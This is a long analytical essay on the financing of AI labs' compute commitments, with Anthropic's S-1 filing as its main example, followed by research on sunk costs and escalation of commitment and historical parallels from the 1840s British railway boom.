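Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives the lowest figure for Anthropic's future cloud purchases, at least $475 billion. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $389.9 billion of that on the October figures, and nearly all the rest would go to the specialist cloud providers Lambda and Nscale. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave a higher figure before the filing became public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down the leaked draft's $750 billion, of which up to $150 billion was still under negotiation.

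| Total, $ billion | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 475 | Cloud purchases, with SpaceX at its maximum | Kahn |
| 517 | Compute deals over 11 months | The Information |
| 542–567 | $417 billion of compute deals, plus $125–150 billion of capacity on Google's chips for 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to 750 | Cloud purchases, chip leases and deals under negotiation | Parekh |
| 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September | Rijo |
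| 900.9 | The same, updated on November 10 | EconoTimes |

Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025. But Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026, with Amazon in April and with SpaceX from May on, so the figure more likely totals deals signed after December 31.

Kahn also gives a total of as much as $750 billion including chip leases. That is exactly the sum of Kahn's $475 billion, Forlini's $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, and the top estimate for the Google chips. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases. Using that figure instead of Forlini's would raise the total to nearly $790 billion. The gap between the two lease figures may be interest, which Forlini's leaves out.

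The $900.9 billion is the most complete total, and half of it, $451.2 billion, is rent on leases that hadn't started by September 30. Companies put a lease on the balance sheet only when it begins, so this half appears in the notes to the accounts. AIStockWire leaves data-centre leases out of its industry total because a tenant often resells the space as cloud computing, and adding the lease to the cloud contract would count the same money twice.

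The payment schedule is more useful than any of the totals for judging whether Anthropic can pay. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Its payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 therefore average about $117 billion a year, roughly three times the annual rate at which it was spending on compute in the third quarter. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, by which time the company could have grown enough to pay it, renegotiated it or failed.

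Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. In June it had $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue it had not yet earned. That equals about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate and 15% of the bills due in the following year. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. So far, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend around nine times as much as they did a year earlier. That is strong evidence of demand, but it does not oblige those customers to keep spending at that level next year.

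### Leases, special-purpose companies and supplier loans

Leasing lets a lab use chips without first raising the money to buy them. The owner is often a special-purpose company, created only to buy the chips, rent them out and repay its lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one such company, for which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The debt included $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, which take losses first.

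The debt belongs to the special-purpose company, so it doesn't appear as borrowing in Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic owes rent instead, and the lenders rely on that rent much as they would rely on loan repayments from Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the special-purpose company would have to rent the chips to someone else or sell them. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of about $35 billion of the debt. A large loss would therefore wipe out the junior lenders and then fall mainly on Broadcom, which has a strong interest in the deal going ahead because it sells the chips.

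Broadcom also lets Anthropic defer the rent on other equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic can pay its quarterly lease fees with up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later. It can't take any of the $42 billion as cash. Interest runs at 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. A billion dollars of rent deferred for five years at 9% would grow to $1.56 billion. The notes help a company that expects to be much richer later, but the interest adds to its losses if that forecast is wrong.

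Cash-flow projections can hide the scale of these arrangements. OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its projected compute bill had risen since February. Stan explains that partners pay for much of the construction. The partners can recover their money only if OpenAI pays them for the capacity.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

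Suppliers also help labs pay for compute by buying shares in them. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems in data centres. Two months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in June, according to Fortune (2026).

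Critics call this circular, because part of a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. The supplier's revenue then looks like evidence of demand when some of it is the supplier's own money. In Anthropic's case, the share that could be circular is fairly small. Under their 2026 agreements, Google has bought about $10 billion of shares and may provide up to $20 billion more, while Amazon has bought $5 billion and may provide up to $15 billion more. If they provide all of it, the total of about $50 billion would equal 22% of the minimum that Anthropic owes the two companies, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

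The conditions on the funding are more worrying than its circularity. Google can defer its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so the money may be delayed when weak sales make Anthropic need it most. Amazon releases its funding in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones, which rewards Anthropic for going ahead with the expansion. These terms sensibly protect the suppliers, but they give little protection to a lab whose forecast was too high.

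Owning shares in a customer also exposes a supplier to losses on both the shares and the contract. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, Google's stake was worth about $135 billion. If a collapse in demand halved that value, Google would lose about $68 billion on paper. That is more than half of what Anthropic has promised to pay Google over seven years, and some of those payments would also be in doubt.

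### Providers that depend on a few customers

A large backlog can depend on a single forecast. AIStockWire attributes roughly $300 billion of contracts to Oracle, all of them with OpenAI, whose annualised revenue is about $50 billion. Microsoft once provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue. Amazon is less exposed, but Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that Amazon Web Services reported in September.

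SpaceX shows how quickly such dependence can develop. One unnamed customer provided 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5%, or about $5.0 billion, in the third, when SpaceX made its first profit as a listed company. Bloomberg reported in October that the customer was Anthropic. If Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other sales stayed the same, Anthropic would provide about half of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic could leave the contracts by the end of May 2027.

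SpaceX told the SEC in June that it wasn't substantially dependent on the deal, because compute was scarce and it could "easily" redeploy the capacity. That was a fair description of the market at the time. But Anthropic would be most likely to leave if demand for AI had fallen, and other labs would probably be cutting back then too.

Lenders may already be worried about providers with no other business. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies and would gain if they failed, which is a reason for some caution about his claim. If he is even partly right, some of the capacity that labs have ordered may never be built, and some of the conditional commitments would lapse.

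### If revenue falls 20% or 40% short

A hypothetical lab plans for $100 billion of revenue next year. It expects to spend $60 billion on compute, close to the 58 cents per dollar of revenue that Anthropic spent in the third quarter, and $25 billion on everything else. Under fixed contracts, it must pay the $60 billion even if sales fall short. Under flexible contracts, it can cut its compute in line with sales but pays 20% more per unit, a premium chosen for illustration.

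| $ billion | On plan | 20% below | 40% below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Compute, fixed contracts | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Profit, fixed contracts | 15 | −5 | −25 |
| Compute, flexible contracts | 72 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Profit, flexible contracts | 3 | −2.6 | −8.2 |

With the flexible contracts, the lab gives up $12 billion of profit in a good year in exchange for a much smaller loss in a bad one. It comes out ahead if revenue falls more than a sixth below plan. The contracts shift part of the loss to the provider, which at 40% below plan receives $28.8 billion less than it expected and has to cover its own debts from what remains.

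The lab can make a loss even if its revenue grows. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. A company of that size that planned for $100 billion and reached $80 billion would have grown by 18% and still made a loss. Fixed costs helped Anthropic when its sales ran ahead of plan. Compute cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later, because sales grew faster than the capacity it had already committed to.

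Flexible contracts help only if lower revenue comes with lower use. Suppose revenue is 20% below plan because rivals have cut prices, but customers use as much computing as expected. The lab then needs all its capacity, pays $72 billion for it and loses $17 billion, compared with a loss of $5 billion under fixed contracts. This is a realistic danger because the price of a given level of AI has been falling quickly, though the price of flexible compute might fall too.

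Anthropic could survive a bad year. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing then raised $81.3 billion, excluding the extra shares the banks took up, according to CBS News. A persistent forecasting error would be harder to absorb, because its commitments grow. Its compute bill averages $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, which at the example's proportions would require $195 billion of annual revenue. If revenue came in 40% below that, compute would use up all of it. Anthropic would then have to cover about $49 billion a year of other costs from its reserves, which would run out in less than five years.

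### How long chips keep their value

If a contract ends early, the provider and its lender depend on what the chips are still worth. Alphabet says its servers generally last six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that the real lifespan was two to three years, and that large technology companies would understate their depreciation (the yearly cost of ageing equipment) by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

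The disagreement is partly about what "last" means. A chip can run for six years and still lose most of its rental value in three if newer chips do the same work with much less power. The table shows the value of the collateral for the $8 billion loan, in $ billion, if the chips lost value evenly over six years or by 40% a year.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips, six-year life | Chips, losing 40% a year |
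|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

If the chips last six years, the lender can recover its money at any point by selling them. If they lose 40% of their value each year, selling them after two years would leave the lender $1.2 billion short. The resale value doesn't matter to the lender while the lab keeps paying, so a long take-or-pay contract can hide the shortfall for years.

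Those who expect chips to have a long useful life argue that older ones can move from training new models to running cheaper ones, and the market in 2026 supports them. Under the June terms, SpaceX charged Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or around $5.30 per chip per hour, in data centres that included Colossus, which had been running since 2024. But almost any working chip is valuable in a shortage. When there is enough capacity, customers can choose the newest chips, and owners of older ones have to cut their prices until the chips no longer earn enough to cover their power bill. The lenders to Anthropic's special-purpose company didn't have to decide who was right, because Broadcom guaranteed more than four-fifths of their money.

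## When past commitments distort judgement, and when continuing is rational

A company that keeps building data centres after its forecasts have fallen may be making the sunk-cost error. This means letting a decision depend on money that is already spent or owed and can't be recovered whatever the company decides. But the company may also continue because the remaining work is worth more than it costs, because its contracts leave no cheaper way out, or because its managers would look bad if they stopped. Construction continues in every case, so an outsider can't identify the reason from that alone.

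### A campus with $6 billion already spent

Suppose a company is building a data-centre campus that will cost $10 billion and be worth nothing until it is finished. The company has spent $6 billion and has $4 billion left to spend when the price of computing drops, and it lowers its estimate of what the finished campus will be worth.

| Expected value when finished, $bn | Gain or loss from spending the last $4bn | Overall result if finished | Overall result if stopped |
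|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −5 | −6 |
| 3 | −1 | −7 | −6 |

If the finished campus would be worth $5 billion, the company should finish it, even though it will have paid $10 billion in total. The campus would be a terrible investment, but that doesn't mean the company should stop. If it would be worth only $3 billion, the company should stop and accept the loss of $6 billion. The $6 billion is included in both of the last two columns, so it can't favour either choice.

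The answer changes if stopping brings in money or costs money. If someone would pay $2 billion for the unfinished site, the company should sell even if the finished campus would be worth $5 billion, because it would lose $4 billion by selling and $5 billion by finishing. If it would owe its contractors $2 billion for cancelling, it should finish even if the campus would be worth only $3 billion, because it would lose $7 billion by finishing and $8 billion by stopping. Money the company owes whether or not it finishes is as sunk as money already paid, so a contract with no exit can make it sensible to complete a campus even when there is no demand for it.

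In the $3 billion case with no cancellation fee, an executive who insists on finishing because the $6 billion would otherwise be wasted is making the sunk-cost error. Another executive may know that finishing loses $1 billion but prefer that to telling the board that the campus was a mistake. The company loses the same amount in both cases, but correcting the calculation would help only the first executive.

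### Training on capacity that must be paid for anyway

Commitments also affect how much a lab trains, and this can be rational. Suppose each block of computing capacity costs $1 billion, plus $0.1 billion in staff and other running costs if the lab uses it. Each extra block adds less to the value of the lab's next model than the one before.

| Block | Value added, $bn | Net gain if the lab has yet to buy it | Net gain if the lab must pay for it anyway |
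|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

A lab that buys capacity as it goes will stop after two blocks, but one with a take-or-pay contract for five should use all five, even though the last adds only $0.2 billion of value for $1.1 billion of total cost. On these figures, the mistake was signing for five. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes a similar case, Thomas Edison's lamp factory, which was running below capacity in the 1880s. Although his associates thought it was a poor idea, Edison raised output by 25%, which added only 2% to costs, and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than their full cost of production but far more than the added cost.

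The argument assumes that the capacity would otherwise sit idle. If the lab could earn $0.6 billion from each spare block by renting it out or using it to serve customers, it should train on three blocks and use the other two to earn that revenue. Capacity has been scarce for much of 2026, so using it for training has meant giving up revenue, even when a lab had already paid for the capacity. The lost revenue would shrink if demand weakened. A lab could then have good reason to run its largest training experiments when the commercial case for them was weakest.

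The size of a training run is therefore poor evidence of what a lab thinks scaling is worth. The model may set a record, and the lab may show it to investors as a reason to buy more capacity, even if the lab would not have bought the chips at full price to train it. New contracts and renewals are better evidence because the lab decides on them before it has committed to any of the cost.

### Experiments on sunk costs and responsibility

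The psychologist Barry Staw ran the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. They then read that the division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had personally picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students in the other three groups, who had inherited the choice or seen the division do well, gave the division chosen earlier less than $10 million on average. The company had already spent the same amount in every group, so Staw's result reflects personal responsibility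 more than sunk costs.

Arkes and Blumer tested sunk costs more directly. They randomly assigned people buying a $15 season ticket at a university theatre to pay full price or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average and each discount group used about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. The customers were spending their own money, which is rare in this research, but there were only 54 of them.

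In their most quoted experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival launches a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. In another group, only 10 of 60 agreed to spend $1 million to start such a plane from nothing. To rule out the worry that a $1 million plane would be shoddy, Arkes and Blumer raised the cost to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

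This comparison doesn't separate the sunk-cost error from a rational decision to finish. Students with the nearly finished project could get a $10 million plane for about $1 million more, an offer neither of the other groups had. Someone who thought an inferior plane might still bring in $2 million should finish it but not start it, just as the company in the campus example should finish at $5 billion. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) note in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that other researchers have also complained that experiments confuse sunk costs with closeness to completion.

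Arkes and Blumer also found that students with a sunk cost gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% for students without one. This optimism might cause the extra spending, or students might use it to justify the spending. Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, tested this by telling half of their 148 students that a reliable marketing department put the chance at 34%.

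| | Invested, with a sunk cost | Invested, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Told the chance was 34% | 26 of 37 | 11 of 38 |
| Not told | 24 of 37 | 7 of 36 |

Holding the odds fixed made little difference to the gap, so optimism can't be its main cause. In another experiment, Arkes and Hutzel asked people to estimate the odds either before or after deciding whether to invest. The estimates averaged 50% before and 57% after. They took this as a sign that people decide first and then raise their estimates to justify the decision. This evidence is weaker, because rationalisation should raise the estimates mainly of people who chose to invest, and Arkes and Hutzel report no significant difference of that kind.

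If Arkes and Hutzel are right, more accurate forecasts won't cure the error. They give the example of the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal project that Congress debated in 1981. Senator Percy told the Senate that no coal company had shown interest in using it, although coal was supposed to be a main cargo. The Senate voted to keep funding it. An AI executive with the same bias could accept evidence of diminishing returns and still approve the next data-centre campus.

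### How well the results have held up

Staw's result has replicated poorly. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which he had found escalation and found none, and some of their participants cut funding after bad news. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), 365 participants simply put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support.

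The evidence that sunk costs cause escalation is stronger than the evidence that responsibility does. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled more than 160 studies and found that people who had already spent more money or time escalated more. Roth and colleagues combined about 100 results and found a moderate average effect of half a standard deviation. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. The effect was about as large for both, but it faded with time for things already paid for, while for projects it was stronger when more time had passed between the first decision and the next. The finding about projects is the more worrying one for AI because data centres take years to build.

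The results of the studies that Roth and colleagues combined varied widely, and some studies found no sunk-cost effect. When researchers sold water purifiers to households in Zambia at different prices, those who paid more didn't use them more. Players in a computerised treasure hunt mostly ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Training in economics didn't reliably protect people from the effect, but for unfinished projects Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students with such training, which is very little evidence for judging a finance chief.

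The kind of feedback people get may matter as much as who they are. In an experiment by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), people repeatedly put money into marketing a software product. Some first received ambiguous results and others clear ones, before everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous results escalated. AI companies get plenty of ambiguous results. A disappointing model may reflect the limits of scaling, poor data or a bug in the training code, and managers who have learned to expect excuses about data or bugs may be slow to recognise a real limit.

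### When uncertainty is a reason to continue, and when to wait

Economists have found several good reasons to continue a project that looks unprofitable. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, describes a project whose first phase costs $1, with a 50% chance that a second phase costing $4 is needed to finish it. The finished project is worth $2.80. Its expected cost is $3, so it seems to lose 20 cents. But the firm can abandon the project if it needs the second phase, so it spends $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80 and gains 40 cents on average. A large training run can make sense for the same reason, since a lab can't learn how well the next model will work without training it.

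In Pindyck's second example, it is better to wait. A project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Starting now earns 20 cents. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, earns $1.20 half the time, or 60 cents on average. The firm learns the cost without spending anything. It can learn about chip prices, customer demand and rivals' results in the same way, so uncertainty about them is a reason to delay. *Investment under Uncertainty*, the 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Pindyck, applies the same reasoning to closing down. A firm that couldn't reopen cheaply may sensibly put up with losses for a while in case conditions improve.

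The learning argument works only if the firm would stop after bad news. If it has signed a contract for both phases of the first project, it again loses 20 cents on average. An AI company can therefore defend a single training run as an experiment, but not a 15-year non-cancellable commitment.

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon add in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that past spending can carry information about how close a project is to success. Suppose a research project will succeed after $5 billion, $10 billion or $15 billion, or never, and all four outcomes are equally likely. The chance that the next $5 billion brings success is one in four at the start, one in three after $5 billion of failure, and one in two after $10 billion. After $15 billion it is zero, so a manager who says that the project has come too far to stop has a point only until then. McAfee and his co-authors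 also argue that people benefit from a reputation for finishing what they start. A lab that often abandoned half-built sites would struggle to persuade anyone to build the next one.

American nuclear plants show how hard it is in practice to tell good reasons for continuing from bad ones. De Bondt and Makhija asked whether sunk costs had influenced utilities' decisions to invest in nuclear plants in *Throwing good money after bad?* (1988), which later writers often cite as evidence that utilities were too slow to abandon uneconomic plants. Pindyck calculated what a utility should have done at the end of 1982, when costs were rising sharply after the Three Mile Island accident. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000, and utilities expected it to cost $1,435 on average.

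| Uncertainty taken into account | Highest expected remaining cost at which to build, $ per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| None | 1,550 |
| How difficult construction will prove | 1,609–1,881 |
| The same, plus moderately unpredictable regulation and prices | 1,260–1,293 |
| The same, plus highly unpredictable regulation and prices | 871–887 |

On the last line, a utility shouldn't have started an average plant, and should have stopped one that was only a quarter built. But a plant that was 40% complete had about $861 per kilowatt left to spend, just under the limit. Two utilities with the same forecasts could both have been right, one to stop and the other to continue, because the second had less left to pay. Pindyck assumes that stopping is free and that work can resume later, which makes stopping look better than it often was. Utilities did sometimes stop very late, as when they cancelled the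 Zimmer plant in Ohio after it was more than 90% complete.

*The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* (2000) reports that utilities' share prices fell when they announced that they were abandoning nuclear plants, even though regulators' treatment of the costs was generally favourable to investors. Utility managers who expected that reaction also had a motive to delay, even if they understood sunk costs.

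### Reputation, and what happens when managers leave

Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut set out the theory of such motives in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989). In their model, a manager learns privately that a project is going badly. Dropping it would reveal to employers that the manager had chosen poorly, and they would offer less pay in future, so the manager keeps quiet and continues. In the $3 billion campus case, stopping saves the company $1 billion. An executive who owns 0.1% of the shares gains $1 million from that and may lose far more in future pay by admitting the mistake, so continuing is rational for the executive but harms the shareholders.

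Observers may also reward persistence. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who didn't. Without an earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. Investors in AI don't always reward persistence, however. They marked Alphabet's shares down sharply in October 2026 after its spending exceeded its cash flow.

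If managers are slow to admit that their own investments have failed, companies should recognise more losses after those managers leave. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Loan losses didn't predict departures, so the banks weren't simply firing people over bad loans.

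That fits both the sunk-cost error and managers protecting their reputations, but new managers also have their own motives for writing off loans. They can blame early write-offs on their predecessors, and lower starting values make later profits look better. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018), a study of Indian banks, adds that incoming chief executives know less about a bank's risks and may change its policies as a result. New Californian managers may therefore have written off some loans that were not so bad.

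*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) comes closer to isolating sunk costs. It studies mergers in which the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. These deals take about three and a half months on average to complete after the agreement, and if the stock market rises in that time, the purchase costs more in dollars. For the median deal of $99 million, a rise of 8.5% adds about $8.4 million. The buyer doesn't choose this increase or hand over any more shares, so the extra cost isn't evidence of how much it wanted the business.

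Guenzel compared 279 acquisitions that buyers later sold with similar ones that they kept. An increase in cost from the lower to the upper quartile reduced the rate of later sales by 8% to 9% in relative terms. The effect shrank by 30% to 50% once the chief executive who had made the purchase stepped down. Guenzel also checked whether market movements affected sales other than by changing the cost. Movements after completion did not predict later sales, and neither did movements in mergers with a price fixed in dollars.

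These results favour a psychological explanation over a reputational one. Young chief executives, who have the most future pay to protect, didn't show a stronger effect. Firms short of money showed a weaker one, presumably because they had to set aside any attachment to past spending. If this carries over to AI, companies with plenty of cash are more likely to make this error than those that must keep borrowing. However, the effect is modest and comes from fairly small changes in cost. Nobody knows whether a commitment of hundreds of billions of dollars would have a proportionally larger effect, or attract so much scrutiny that the effect disappeared.

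### Telling the explanations apart in an AI company

The four explanations lead to different behaviour when circumstances change, and outsiders can observe some of it.

| Event | Sunk-cost error | Rational completion | Protecting reputations | No way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap exit becomes possible | Stays, and cites past spending | Leaves if the remaining cost exceeds the value | Stays if leaving would be embarrassing | Leaves |
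| Results disappoint | Sees them as encouraging | Lowers its forecast | Withholds them or changes the measure | Lowers its forecast but keeps paying |
| New chief executive arrives | Often writes assets down | Changes little | Often writes assets down | Changes little until contracts expire |
| A new site needs approval | Approves it to rescue the old ones | Judges it on its own merits | Approves it if refusal would look like doubt | Turns it down |

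The most useful sign that past commitments are distorting a firm's judgement is continued spending when it could leave at little cost, since contracts can't explain that choice. Anthropic, for example, will be able to leave its SpaceX agreements from spring 2027. If computing capacity is still scarce then, staying will be little evidence of its motives. Staying would be more suspicious if similar capacity were available elsewhere for much less and Anthropic's own chips were underused.

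A change in how a company measures success is harder to judge. Developers have a sound reason to look beyond loss, because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. A company is probably trying to measure better if it announces a new measure before it knows the results and reports the old one alongside it for a while, but it is probably protecting somebody if it drops a measure in the quarter when the results turn bad. Withheld results need the same care, because AI companies also keep good results from competitors. Withholding is more suspicious when a company has published a curve for several generations of models and stops when the curve bends.

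Write-downs under a new manager suggest that the previous one had put them off, but they don't show whether that person was mistaken or dishonest. Outsiders can check whether the new values are realistic by comparing them with what similar chips sell or rent for. If the new values are well below market prices, the new manager may just be making next year's profits look better.

The two kinds of bad judgement differ most in what managers say in private. An executive making the sunk-cost error will be as hopeful in internal forecasts as in public ones, or will admit that the odds are poor but argue that the company has spent too much to stop. An executive protecting a reputation will have seen a gloomier forecast than the one given to shareholders. Internal forecasts rarely become public unless a court orders their release, so outsiders may not learn which kind of bad judgement was involved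 until years after the money was spent.

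## Railway shares in the 1840s and fibre networks in the 1990s

Two earlier building booms happened long enough ago that outsiders can compare the forecasts used to raise money with what customers eventually paid. British investors in the 1840s backed new railways partly because they believed the first lines had attracted more traffic than anyone expected. American companies in the late 1990s laid optical fibre partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Both beliefs were originally based on real measurements, but construction continued after they had become hard to defend.

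### What the first railways seemed to prove

Promoters in the 1830s forecast a railway line's revenue by hiring traffic takers, who counted the coaches and wagons already using the roads. The promoters usually assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches had. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares forecasts with results for six prominent lines, using figures that the historian M. C. Reed gathered.

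| Six railways, £ million | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 5.69 | 11.60 |
| Annual revenue | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Annual running costs | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Annual profit | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Profit as a share of construction cost | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Annual profit came within about a tenth of the forecast, but the lines cost twice as much as planned, so the return was less than half what investors had expected. Revenue kept growing, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 it was within 5% or 10% of the forecasts made in the 1830s. Those forecasts were impressively accurate, given that hardly anyone had used railways when the traffic takers counted traffic for them.

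Investors in the 1840s believed that railway traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations", and critics repeated this as readily as promoters did. It was true of passenger numbers. The Midland Railway carried 1.81 million people in 1845, while the forecasts for the lines that merged to form it had totalled 551,000. But most passengers travelled only part of the way, and many paid less per mile than forecasters had assumed. Across the industry, revenue was roughly as expected even though passenger numbers were far higher.

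In a book completed in December 1835, the science writer Dionysius Lardner told railway speculators to expect twice as many passengers as the road had carried. In the next edition, six months later, he raised the multiple to three. Two months after that, he told a scientific meeting in Bristol that "the law of increase was fourfold". Others at the meeting objected that he had too little data, but within a week the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway had printed the fourfold figure in a report to shareholders, some of whom were worried about rising costs.

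The rule changed how people read official forecasts. If traffic takers assumed that passenger numbers would double, but they quadrupled, the forecasts must be much too low. Promoters in the mid-1840s mostly forecast returns of about 7%. Investors treated that as a safe minimum and hoped for 10%, which a few of the best lines were already paying.

Railway investors in the 1840s had learned not to take a crash too seriously. Railway shares had boomed in the mid-1830s and then collapsed, but *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the boom was profitable for investors in the end. A few years after the collapse, the people who had sold seemed to have simply lost their nerve. That was a reasonable lesson to draw from one case, and it gave investors a reason to hold on when prices fell again.

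### Partly paid shares

Railway companies collected the price of their shares in stages. A company might sell a £50 share for a £5 deposit and demand the other £45 in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. A shareholder who failed to pay could lose the shares or be sued. The table, which excludes interest and dividends, shows how paying in instalments affected an investor who had paid only the deposit.

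| Value of a fully paid share, £ | Value with £45 still to pay, £ | Gain or loss on the £5 deposit, £ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | +10 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | −5 |
| 30 | −15 | −20 |

A 20% rise in the railway's value tripled the investor's money, which helps explain why so many people bought shares. After a 40% fall, the investor had lost four times the deposit and would have had to pay someone to take the share.

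Calls therefore worked somewhat like a take-or-pay contract. An investor who signed up in 1845 and lost faith in 1846 still owed the money in 1847 and 1848, so companies could keep building with money that investors had promised when they were more hopeful. But the obligation fell on thousands of individuals, and some couldn't pay.

The calls also made falling share prices harder to interpret. Prices could fall because shareholders were selling some shares to pay the calls on others, or because the new lines were going to earn very little. Many observers blamed the calls. This was plausible, since the calls did drain investors' savings, and it implied that prices would recover once the building stopped. As long as people believed this, they could put off considering whether the new lines would earn very little.

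### Building after the fall in share prices

Parliament had to authorise each line, and its decisions show when enthusiasm peaked. The figures below come from Odlyzko.

| Year | Miles authorised | Share prices and spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | |
| 1844 | 805 | |
| 1845 | 2,700 | Share index peaks at 167.9 in July |
| 1846 | 4,538 | |
| 1847 | 1,354 | Construction spending peaks at about £44 million |
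| 1848 | 371 | |
| 1849 | | Share index bottoms out at 60.5 in October |
| 1850 | 8 | Spending still higher than in any year before 1845 |

The £44 million spent on railways in 1847 was nearly as much as the national government's entire budget of about £50 million. Railway builders employed about twice as many men that year as the British Army had soldiers, according to Odlyzko. Share prices had already been falling for two years, and they fell for two more, by 64% in all. The novelist Charlotte Brontë wrote in late 1849 that her shares, originally £50, had once stood at £120 and were down to £20.

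The two-year gap between the peaks in share prices and spending doesn't prove that companies were building lines they no longer believed in. Work usually began about a year after Parliament approved a line and then took several more, so spending in 1847 was bound to be high. Many shareholders also still expected good dividends that year. The spending in 1850 is better evidence. By then companies had slashed their dividends, investors had learned that George Hudson, the most powerful railway chairman in the country, had been manipulating his companies' accounts, and hardly anyone was still enthusiastic. Odlyzko argues that work continued because so much money had already gone in that people preferred a small return on a finished line to nothing from an abandoned one.

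That may have been good sense, although it sounds like the sunk-cost error. Odlyzko finds that construction typically cost 50% more than forecast, running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue fell 30% to 40% short. Together, these errors would turn a forecast return of 7% into one of about 2.5%. British government bonds paid roughly 3.5%, so nobody should have started such a line. But if a company had already spent 60% of the cost, finishing would earn more than 6% on the remaining 40%.

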